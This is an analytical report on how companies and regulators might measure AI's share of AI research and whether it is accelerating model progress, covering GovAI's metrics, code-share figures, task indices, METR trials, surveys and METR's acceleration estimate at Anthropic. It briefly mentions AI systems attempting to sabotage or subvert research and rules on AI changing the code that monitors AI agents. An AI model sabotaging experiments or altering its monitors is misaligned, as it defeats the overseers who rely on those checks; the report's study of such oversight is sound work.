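Automating labour in general looks much more valuable than automating R&D. A 1% increase in US labour raises output by about 0.6%, which Epoch AI thinks is around five times the effect of a 1% increase in R&D. The economy also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Even on the generous assumption that R&D causes all growth in total factor productivity, its effect on output would be only half that of labour. A business also has less reason to use its AI for research than for work it can charge for, because most gains from R&D go to other companies.

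Epoch AI adds that research is hard to automate. It reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of them. It therefore expected AI to take over many ordinary jobs first. This part of the argument has held up less well for research on AI, most of which happens on a computer. OpenAI's agents now run for more hours than its researchers work, and their use has grown faster in research than in the company's other teams. People still steer much of that work, so it is far from fully automated.

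The rest of the argument may well be right, but a threshold for automated research could still make sense. It is meant to detect a change in the speed of AI development, which has little to do with research's share of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. More capable models find better algorithms, which make the next models more capable. This loop needs only the narrow capabilities, so AI progress could accelerate while GDP barely moved. METR (2026) says that the effect on progress depends on the strength of this feedback, and that the least certain link is how much algorithmic improvement speeds up as models become more capable. RAND is concerned that such acceleration could outpace governments' ability to respond.

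Epoch AI answers that experiments and researchers' effort are probably complements, so a loop running only on better software would soon stall for lack of compute. It estimates that if σ is as low as the 0.7 found in manufacturing, the process would end before software becomes ten times as efficient. The disagreement about feedback therefore depends on the same unknown quantity as the laboratory's contribution, and the growth statistics do not help resolve it.

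If speed is the concern, though, a dollar figure is an awkward measure, because it also depends on the size of the laboratory. The hypothetical laboratory gets 7% more research out of a $10bn budget, which is worth $0.7bn. If a smaller laboratory got 50% more research out of a $1bn budget, the gain would be worth $0.5bn. A threshold of $0.6bn would cover the first laboratory but not the second, even though the second had sped up much more.

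## Measuring how much research AI does inside a company

The calculations for the invented laboratory assumed that AI had doubled each researcher's output. A real company would have to measure the actual increase, or settle for something easier to observe, such as how much of its code AI writes.

In March 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, published *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which proposes 14 measures. Four track how well people oversee AI's work, for instance by counting the times an AI system tried to sabotage an experiment. The other ten relate to how much of the research AI does. The table lists those ten from easiest to hardest to collect, using the paper's ratings.

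| Measure | Data needed | Ease of collection | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing as a share of research spending (capital share) | Research accounts | High | Whether the computing replaced people or paid for bigger training runs |
| Staff reports of AI use and time saved | Regular surveys | High | Any gap between what staff believe and what happened |
| AI's scores on research tasks | Benchmark tests | High | Vague goals, long projects, coordination |
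| Split of computing between uses | Usage records sorted by purpose | Moderate to high | Work that now needs less computing |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Personnel records | Moderate to high | Other reasons for hiring or cutting staff |
| Actions that AI may take without approval | Internal access rules | Moderate to high | Exceptions, and approvals given without a proper look |
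| Yearly fall in the computing needed for a fixed score | Tests of models at several compute budgets | Moderate to high | Whether AI caused the improvement |
| Researchers' time by activity | Time-tracking software | Moderate | Mental effort, and thinking away from the screen |
| Results of people, AI, and both together on the same tasks | Controlled trials | Moderate | Work outside the trial |
| AI's part in major decisions | A questionnaire at each decision | Low to moderate | Whether the decisions were any good |

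### Spending, staff and computing

The capital share is easy to calculate because companies already track research spending for budgets and taxes. Chan and colleagues expect it to rise as AI takes over work from people. But it would barely change at a laboratory that already spends most of its money on computing. The invented laboratory pays researchers $1bn and spends $9bn on computing, so its capital share is 90%. Adding $0.2bn of AI that doubles every researcher's output raises the share to 90.2%. If the laboratory instead used no AI and spent another $5bn on computing for larger training runs, the share would rise to 93.3%.

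The capital share would rise more if the laboratory laid off researchers, but that may happen very late. Chan and colleagues point out that people can become more valuable as AI takes over the tasks around them. A company may therefore keep hiring as long as it needs people for even one essential task, such as choosing the research direction. Outsiders can at least estimate headcount from sources such as LinkedIn.

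The share of a company's computing budget used for internal inference, which means running models for its own staff, is a better guide. In the example, this share rises from zero to about 2%, a change that usage records would show clearly. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing internal inference with the computing that serves customers, to separate automation from ordinary growth. Like spending on AI, though, internal inference can fall when models become cheaper to run.

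Companies can evidently separate the computing they use for AI-driven research from the rest. Anthropic estimated that safety work received about 6% of the computing it used for AI research in one week of July, and about 12% of the part that went to AI-driven research, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic must already have made this separation to calculate the second percentage. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic considers both estimates conservative.

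### AI's share of the code

Companies publish AI's share of new code, although it is not among GovAI's 14 measures. Alphabet told investors early in 2026 that AI generated 50% of new code at Google, a figure that Chan and colleagues cite as evidence of adoption. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of its new code in May 2026. That share was in the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

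Anthropic's 80% figure is the share of lines its staff merged into the production codebase that it can attribute to Claude. Its leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Google's 50% figure is for "new code", which could be measured either way, so the gap between 50% and 80% doesn't show that Anthropic has automated more.

The 80% figure is probably too low. Anthropic says its attribution system has gaps, and that the remaining lines include some that other software generated automatically. Its engineers now each merge about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If they wrote the remaining 20% by hand, they would be typing about 1.6 times as much code as they merged in total in 2024, which is unlikely now that they have AI agents.

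Code share also can hardly rise once AI writes most of the code, even if the amount of code keeps growing. A 50% threshold would already cover Anthropic and might cover Google. Whether a company met a 95% threshold would depend largely on how well its attribution system worked.

### Why more code is not the same amount of extra research

Anthropic calls the eightfold increase in code "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Human review also became a bottleneck as AI produced more code.

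Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years.

The same dilution appears in software more generally. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30% (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, 2026). Research has no exact counterpart to a release. The number of experiments comes closer than lines of code, and OpenAI reports that its researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since its records began in January 2025. But OpenAI's computing power also grew substantially over that period, so the increase can't all be due to AI.

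Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for researcher uplift. He starts from a simple model of a researcher's output:

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

C is the amount of code, N is the amount of a researcher's other work, and β is the share of working time spent coding before AI. The formula has the same form as the earlier one for labour and compute, but it describes one researcher's work rather than a whole laboratory's. If C rises by a factor of M while N stays the same, output rises by a factor of M^β. Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, so β is 0.5. With M equal to 8, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

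This version of the model fixes the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, σ, at exactly 1. For other values, Kwa derives

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

where g is how much faster AI makes an hour of coding and U is the researcher uplift. The table gives his results for M = 8.

| σ | Speed-up in coding (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
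| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes from row to row. When σ is low, code and other work are complements, so researchers move their time to other tasks and would produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster. When σ is high, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a modest speed-up is enough. The differences in speed-up and in time spent coding cancel almost exactly when code output has risen by a factor of about 7.4, which happens to be close to 8.

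The result is far more sensitive to β, which Kwa set at a half because that was roughly the median view of the people he asked. The simple formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if coding took up 30% of the job before AI, and 4.3 if it took up 70%. Kwa says a more thorough analysis should vary β.

Kwa also lists reasons why a line of code may be worth less than before. AI may write more lines for the same function. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as an uncertain central estimate, which reduces the eightfold increase to about 4.4. If AI also speeds up low-stakes code more than important code, the uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers may also write code that is barely useful, such as a web page for viewing a project's task list, or write code because working with agents is fun.

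Other considerations raise the estimate. The model assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made the rest of the job 1.3 times as productive, the basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa settles on about 2.5.

Kwa warns at the start of his post that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. His colleague Nate Rush finds a twofold uplift plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on a single metric. Rush thinks AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it might have very little value, which would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code. Kwa's basic formula then gives an uplift of 1.6. For the invented laboratory, with b at 0.1, AI's contribution is worth $1.1bn a year at an uplift of 2.8 and $0.5bn at an uplift of 1.6, so the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the $1bn threshold.

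Records of how researchers spend their time would narrow this down. σ would be about 0.5 if Anthropic's researchers now spent 17% of their time coding, and about 2 if they spent 83%. Chan and colleagues propose software that uses AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen. A shift from writing code and designing experiments to instructing AI and checking its output would be strong evidence of automation. Staff may well object to such software on privacy grounds. A company that kept no records before AI arrived can't now measure β, the most important number in Kwa's calculation.

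### Rating the work task by task

Counting code doesn't show who decided what to build. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) covers the whole job. O\*NET is a database that describes the tasks in about 1,000 US occupations, but its entries are too broad to show much about an AI laboratory, so Epoch AI made its own list. The list has more than sixty tasks in six groups, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Epoch AI rated current AI on each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement.

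The important boundary is between levels 3 and 4. At level 3 ("collaborates"), AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and fits the pieces together. At level 4 ("leads"), AI completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, redirects it and approves the output.

Anthropic used this scale for its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026. According to Mint, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude either collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, and it had not reached level 5 in any area that Anthropic measured. The company used its own models to rate the work, based on Slack messages and other work records. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

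The index is a much better measure than code share of how much research AI does, because it covers planning and analysis as well as programming. But it depends heavily on where the rater draws the line between levels. If Claude leads 26% of the work and at least collaborates on 90%, then about 64% is at level 3. If a slightly more generous rater moved half of that to level 4, the index would rise from 26% to 58% with no change in how anyone worked. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective", and Anthropic's models had to base theirs on written records.

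How tasks are weighted also matters. If a laboratory has nine routine tasks that take an hour each and one that takes a month, AI could lead 90% of the tasks but only about 5% of the hours of work. Epoch AI accepts that the list may also go out of date, since AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research.

OpenAI has used Epoch AI's list differently, to sort the text that its researchers' coding agents produce. In January, most of this text was code for research and infrastructure. By August, all categories had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a very small share. That fits OpenAI's statement that people set its research priorities. However, a decision may need very little text, so the volume of text could understate AI's part in planning.

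OpenAI also looked at how often agents needed help. It used an AI classifier to find tasks with a clear outcome and to estimate how long each would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But a human intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

Anthropic reports higher success rates than OpenAI, but the percentages don't show whose agents are more independent, because the companies define success and group tasks differently. On the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff gave to Claude Code, the success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged the sessions and counted one as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. OpenAI counts tasks as successful even if someone stepped in, and it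 groups them by length rather than by how open-ended they are.

How often researchers step in can understate how much their help matters, since someone who steps in only twice during a long task may still supply much of what makes it succeed. In another test, Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had led a session off course and had several models suggest a better next step. A Claude model that could see how the session ended preferred the suggestions of Anthropic's best model of November 2025 to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and those of its best model of April 2026 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

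Chan and colleagues point out that bottlenecks also distort measures of this kind. Automating the last task that only people could do might speed up research dramatically, but an index of tasks would rise by only a point or two.

### Trials with and without AI

An experiment could in principle measure uplift directly. Researchers would do a randomly chosen set of tasks with AI and the rest without it, and the difference in time or quality would be AI's effect.

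METR ran the best-known trial of this sort with 16 experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had sped them up by about 20%. The result is out of date as a measure of AI's usefulness, because the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's. It is still good evidence that people can misjudge the effect of AI on their own work.

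A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these numbers unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger.

The trial had trouble because AI had become more useful. Many developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they left out some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer wrote that they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The trial therefore lost the people and tasks for which AI made the biggest difference. Developers who ran several agents at once also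 found it hard to say how long any single task had taken.

METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, and trials in which everyone gets the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to do all their work either with or without AI. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more developers might refuse to join. A laboratory could order its staff to take part, though it would lose more research time to the experiment as its AI improved.

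Tests that compare people with AI working alone avoid this difficulty, and AI now does very well on some of them. Anthropic gave Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent a week on it and closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Such a test gives early warning of what AI could do in a laboratory, but it doesn't measure how much of the work AI does there now.

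### Asking the people who use it

Surveys are cheap and can cover work that no experiment could reproduce. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more value they produced with it. The median answer for speed was 3 times. The median for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

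METR had expected the gain in speed to be larger than the gain in value, because people also use AI for jobs of little value. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project didn't need one. METR considers the gain in value closer to what matters for the pace of AI research, but harder for people to estimate.

To measure value, METR asked people how long they would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves their employer would have had to hire, and what fraction of the value they could have produced without AI. Answers to the first and third questions should have been about the same, but they differed noticeably. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident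 that both had overstated the gain.

The median respondent also put the gain in value for March 2025 at 1.3 times. METR's first trial, which was running that month, found that AI slowed its developers down. The two groups did different work, so the respondents may still have been right, but the contrast suggests caution. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may have been unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

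Polls inside AI companies have similar problems. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that AI had raised their output about fourfold, which Anthropic thinks is somewhat too high. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the sample size, wording and framing of the company's survey of model use. METR advises companies to ask about value, and to survey managers or staff who study productivity, who may have a more grounded view.

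### Which measures could carry a legal threshold

A law needs a quantity that two auditors would measure similarly, which rules out surveys as the trigger for oversight. If staff knew their answers could bring in the regulator, an honest poll would be hard to run, and whether the median was 1.9 or 2.1 could depend on a few people's moods. Trials are too slow and depend on people agreeing to work without AI. Surveys and trials would still help a regulator judge whether a threshold based on another measure was set at a sensible level.

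The amount of computing that AI agents use on a company's own research looks like the most suitable basis for a first threshold among the quantities companies already record. Companies meter and plan for it, as they do for training compute, and it fills the largest gap in existing compute rules. The law should probably count the total amount rather than its ratio to the computing that serves customers. With a ratio, a company could double its automated research and stay below the threshold because its products were selling well. The regulator would have to revise the threshold as models became cheaper to run.

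Permission lists could support a simpler rule without a numerical threshold. A duty might begin when a company lets AI start a large training run, or change the code that monitors AI agents, without a person's approval. An auditor can check what the access rules allow, and could then sample the approvals to see whether people examined the requests. The rule would not cover a laboratory where AI did nearly all the research but people still approved each run.

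A task index like Anthropic's comes closest to measuring what lawmakers would want to know. For use in law, it would need a fixed list of tasks, stated weights, and outside raters who score a sample of the work. Even then, it would be better suited to a second stage, after a company's internal computing has already drawn attention, because the line between "collaborates" and "leads" is subjective.

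Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, but they don't propose thresholds. They name several promising subjects for the reports: the split of computing, the capital share, AI's part in major decisions, and attempts by AI to subvert research. They suggest that governments might receive some of this information as industry-wide totals, which would protect commercial secrets but couldn't show which company had crossed a threshold.

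Most of these measures are lagging indicators, so how often companies report matters as much as what they report. Anthropic's index went from under 1% to 26% in six months. With annual reports, a regulator could have seen the low figure, set a threshold of 10%, and not learned until the next report that the company had passed it.

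## Measuring whether AI speeds up AI progress

Computing use, lines of code and task ratings all describe how a company does its research. A regulator could instead look at the results, by checking whether the company's models are improving faster than they used to. It would then not have to decide what a line of code is worth or who led a project. But models also improve faster when a company buys more chips or hires better people, so the regulator would have to work out how much of any speed-up came from AI.

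### Dividing the new rate by the old one

The calculation starts with a capability index, which gives each model one score based on many benchmarks. A single benchmark doesn't last long enough, because the best models soon get nearly everything right. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, counts 37 benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). An analyst plots the models' scores against their dates, fits one straight line to a baseline period and another to the recent period, and compares the slopes:

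acceleration factor = index points gained per year now ÷ index points gained per year in the baseline period

Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, called AECI. In the LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of this index and estimated the recent trend at 29 points a year. METR estimates that the recent rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, so the earlier rate must have been about 15 points a year. After a year at the new pace, Anthropic's best model would be about 14 points ahead of the old trend.

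The acceleration factor depends on the scale used to measure progress as well as on the models. Suppose the longest task that AI can usually complete takes a person one hour in the first year, then two, four and eight hours in the following years. The yearly gain in hours doubles each time, which looks like rapid acceleration, but on a logarithmic scale the gain is the same every year and the acceleration factor is 1. Epoch AI uses the logarithm of this task length, which METR calls the time horizon, when it looks for acceleration. A law would have to fix the scale in advance, because nothing in the data shows which one is right.

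Growth rates are less sensitive than levels to some measurement errors. METR estimates time horizons from how long people take to do each task, and those times are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in them could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizon's doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models alike mostly cancels out. The error would not cancel if METR had recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test.

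The baseline also needs fixed dates. If a law compared each year with the one before, a company that doubled its pace and then kept it up would have a factor of 2 in the first year and 1 in the next. It would drop out of oversight while still moving twice as fast as before. With a fixed baseline the factor stays at 2, but a company that had a bad year in the baseline period will look fast for as long as the law uses that baseline.

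### Two years of progress in one

The most detailed attempt to calculate the factor for one company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. METR saw scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, and records of spending on AI agents. It also held about 15 interviews.

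*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes METR's conclusions. On the AECI index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. The lower figure is reasonably below the confidence interval, because the interval covers noise in the scores but not the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing.

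NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team did not fully agree on the result. The public also has to take more on trust than usual, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Including unreleased models noticeably raises the estimate. Anthropic's own document on a released model, Haiku 5.5, gave a factor of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October.

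thezvi accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, and otherwise no change of pace. A line fitted across a jump is steeper even if progress was no faster after the jump than before it. dprkay finds that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits METR's data quite well. dprkay also notes that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and score within 1.7 points of them, and suspects that the models in each pair share the same initial training. If so, the unreleased models add less evidence about the trend than their number suggests.

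The table shows how far the factor moves with these choices.

| What the estimate includes | Acceleration factor | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's document on Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report | At least 1.5 | thezvi |
| Anthropic's document on Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | Infobae |
| METR's main estimate, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | thezvi |
| METR's alternative ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 | Bot Mutiny |
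| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 | Bot Mutiny |
| A jump at Mythos, then a steeper slope | 1.63 after the jump | dprkay |

A legal threshold of 1.8 would cover Anthropic under METR's main estimate but not under the estimate published with Haiku 5.5, although most of the underlying models are presumably the same. If the law instead required the whole confidence interval to be above the threshold, no threshold higher than 1.5 would cover Anthropic.

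The estimate of 1.4 fits METR's conclusion least well. METR suggests it may be lower either because Anthropic's early scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the early scores were too low, some of the apparent speed-up was not real.

### Working out AI's share

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and stresses how uncertain this is. The percentage applies only to the increase in speed, so at a total factor of 1.9, AI contributes 80% of 0.9, or 0.72. The AI-attributable acceleration is therefore about 1.7, and without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. If AI's share stayed at 80%, AI-attributable acceleration would reach a threshold of 2 when the total factor reached 2.25. Anthropic's policy concerns acceleration attributable to AI, and METR's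 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early warning threshold.

METR reached its guess partly by ruling out other causes. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. That addresses a worry Todd had raised about an earlier burst of progress, which he thought might reflect an unusually large and unsustainable increase in compute. METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. Interviews and surveys are consistent with a doubling, though METR finds them hard to interpret.

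In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them around 12 times as productive in October, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because making employees faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

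The formula for the invented laboratory shows how large this second problem could be. A researcher uplift of u multiplies research output by u^b, where b is the elasticity of research output to research labour. The table applies the formula to several estimates of uplift at Anthropic. The lowest, from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, is a low-confidence guess that AI sped up the staff's work about 1.55 times.

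| Estimate of researcher uplift | Research output if b = 0.1 | Research output if b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Redwood Research) | 1.04 times | 1.14 times |
| 2.5 (Kwa, from the growth in code) | 1.10 times | 1.32 times |
| 4 (Anthropic's poll in March) | 1.15 times | 1.52 times |
| 12 (Slack polls in October) | 1.28 times | 2.11 times |

If b is 0.3, AI would have to make each researcher about six times as productive to raise output 1.7 times. The careful estimates are well below that, and only the polls that METR distrusts are above it. The gap may be even wider, because some of the progress on an index comes from larger training runs. If that contribution did not change, research would have to speed up by more than 1.7 times to compensate.

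This mismatch has several possible explanations. The lower estimates describe the first half of 2026, and the uplift may have risen since. AI might also make experiments cheaper, which the formula leaves out because it only counts AI's help to researchers. Or AI may have caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks. METR itself did not expect a clear speed-up. In the German version of its report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR explains that research has diminishing returns and progress depends on computing, so a marked acceleration would probably require much more of some other input.

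A survey at OpenAI suggests a smaller effect. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If researchers regard both sacrifices as equal to losing the agents, the same formula gives

0.7^(1−b) = 0.6^b

so b is about 0.41, and losing the agents would cut output by about 19%. Put the other way round, the agents raise output by about 23%. This is far from a doubling, but it rests on two hypothetical questions, and people who lost the newest agents might still have older ones. It also implies a higher b than either value in the table. With b at 0.41, an uplift of just under 4 would be enough to raise output 1.7 times.

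### Progress on tasks that are easy to mark

METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, meaning those a program or language model can grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, contrast these with "messy" tasks that are harder to define. An AI system could improve much more slowly at deciding which experiment is worth running than at passing tests. Companies can also train models more easily on tasks with clear answers, so benchmark scores may improve first.

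In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses evidence from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what AI does in real research. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that agents completed with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's time horizon would predict. This is a strong objection to using benchmarks to forecast when AI could do a month of research unaided. It bears less directly on the acceleration factor, because a company can speed up compared with its own past and still fall short of a forecast.

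OpenAI's newer figures show fast improvement but large gaps between types of work. Agents' estimated success on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. In October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Nobody can convert these figures into an acceleration factor, because the figures include no baseline from before AI agents became useful.

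An index might also understate progress. METR found signs that growth on AECI has sometimes lagged behind growth in real-world impact, possibly because a small gain in reliability can make an agent useful for a whole job, where before someone had to check every step. So the restriction to well-specified tasks makes METR's estimate less certain, and the estimate could be too high or too low.

### A new acceleration or a late one?

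On Epoch AI's public index, the ECI, by contrast, the best score by any company began to rise faster in 2024 and has climbed at a roughly steady rate since. Epoch AI analyzed data from 2023 onward and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures: the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. It links this acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest predicted these measures best. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

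In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist uses this history to challenge METR's explanation. The break in 2024 was a speed-up at OpenAI, whose models then led the field. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. The blogger points out that if coding agents had caused a second doubling on top of the first, the frontier would now be moving at about four times its original pace, and it isn't. Each company's rate has doubled only once, and Anthropic's doubling may come from training reasoning models on a large scale, a benefit that OpenAI's models got about a year earlier.

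METR's result and Epoch AI's can both be correct, as a made-up example with two companies shows. The first company's score rises by 15 points a year throughout. The second company starts well behind, and its score rises by 8 points a year at first and by 15 later, so its acceleration factor is about 1.9. But the first company has the best score in the industry, and that score rises by 15 points every year, so the industry's acceleration factor is 1. If the second company later took the lead and kept improving at the same pace, the industry's rate would still be 15 points a year.

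The example leaves out that, in the real data, Anthropic's trend before its break was slightly steeper than OpenAI's had been. Nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic is now moving faster than OpenAI, which is how it caught up. If Anthropic stays ahead at that pace, the public frontier should start to rise faster too, but only once Anthropic releases the models METR has already counted.

METR accepts much of the objection. It says it may be overestimating the acceleration, partly because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and it attributes much of the change in late 2025 to causes other than AI. It claims that AI has since become the main cause of the higher speed. That is hard to test from public scores, because the speed would also stay high if reasoning models were the cause. OpenAI's rate remained high after 2024, when agents were too weak to be the cause.

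Further acceleration during 2026 would help distinguish the two explanations, because it would be hard to attribute to a method that Anthropic adopted in 2025. A steady pace would fit the late-arrival explanation well. METR saw signs that some growth rates have increased again recently. The estimates from its successive comparisons with Anthropic's figures have also risen, from at least 1.5 to 1.7 to 1.9. But these estimates share most of their data and their uncertainties overlap, so the rise is only weak evidence of a continuing trend.

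Whether a law should use a company's own trend or the industry's depends on the law's purpose. If the aim is to find a company where something unusual is happening, the law should compare that company with its own past, although a company that adopts a known method late will sometimes trigger the threshold. The industry's best score is more relevant if the aim is to know whether AI as a whole is advancing faster than governments can respond, but it would miss a laboratory that was behind the leaders and accelerating rapidly.

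### The computing that agents use

Ball, who now works at OpenAI and writes in a personal capacity, raises a different objection in Hyperdimensional. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but agents that write code, design experiments and produce synthetic data run on inference compute, which every leading laboratory has expanded enormously since METR's baseline period. Ball also mentions critics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, one or more of whom argued that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing faster than its models' capabilities.

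AI agents need this computing to write code and do research, so its growth arguably supports METR's explanation. But Ball's point changes what the 80% means. Without agents, Anthropic could have used some of those chips for experiments and improved its models somewhat faster anyway. AI's contribution is smaller compared with that alternative than if the chips would have sat idle. METR had records of Anthropic's spending on agents, but the published percentage doesn't show which alternative METR assumed.

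Ball thinks METR's study is good evidence of what he calls weak recursion, in which a technology is an important input in making better versions of itself. For example, railways carried the materials for more railways, and programmers use software to write software. In strong recursion, a technology would plan and develop its successor on its own, and Ball sees almost no evidence of this at either company. Staff interviewed by METR likewise said that AI currently speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

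Anthropic has not disputed the main finding. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his reply, in which he promised the company's own analysis within weeks.

### When the feedback sustains itself

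If AI has doubled the pace of research, the feedback between better AI and faster research could raise the pace again, or it could fade. In METR's *Notes*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduce *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* as a model of whether such feedback could be strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". A simplified loop of this kind, borrowed from the standard economics of growth, needs one equation:

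g = k × A^(a − d)

A is the quality of the AI, and g is how fast it improves, in per cent a year. When AI gets 1% better, research increases by a%. Because the easy discoveries come first, research must increase by d% after each 1% improvement to keep g constant. The term k covers everything else, including staff and computing.

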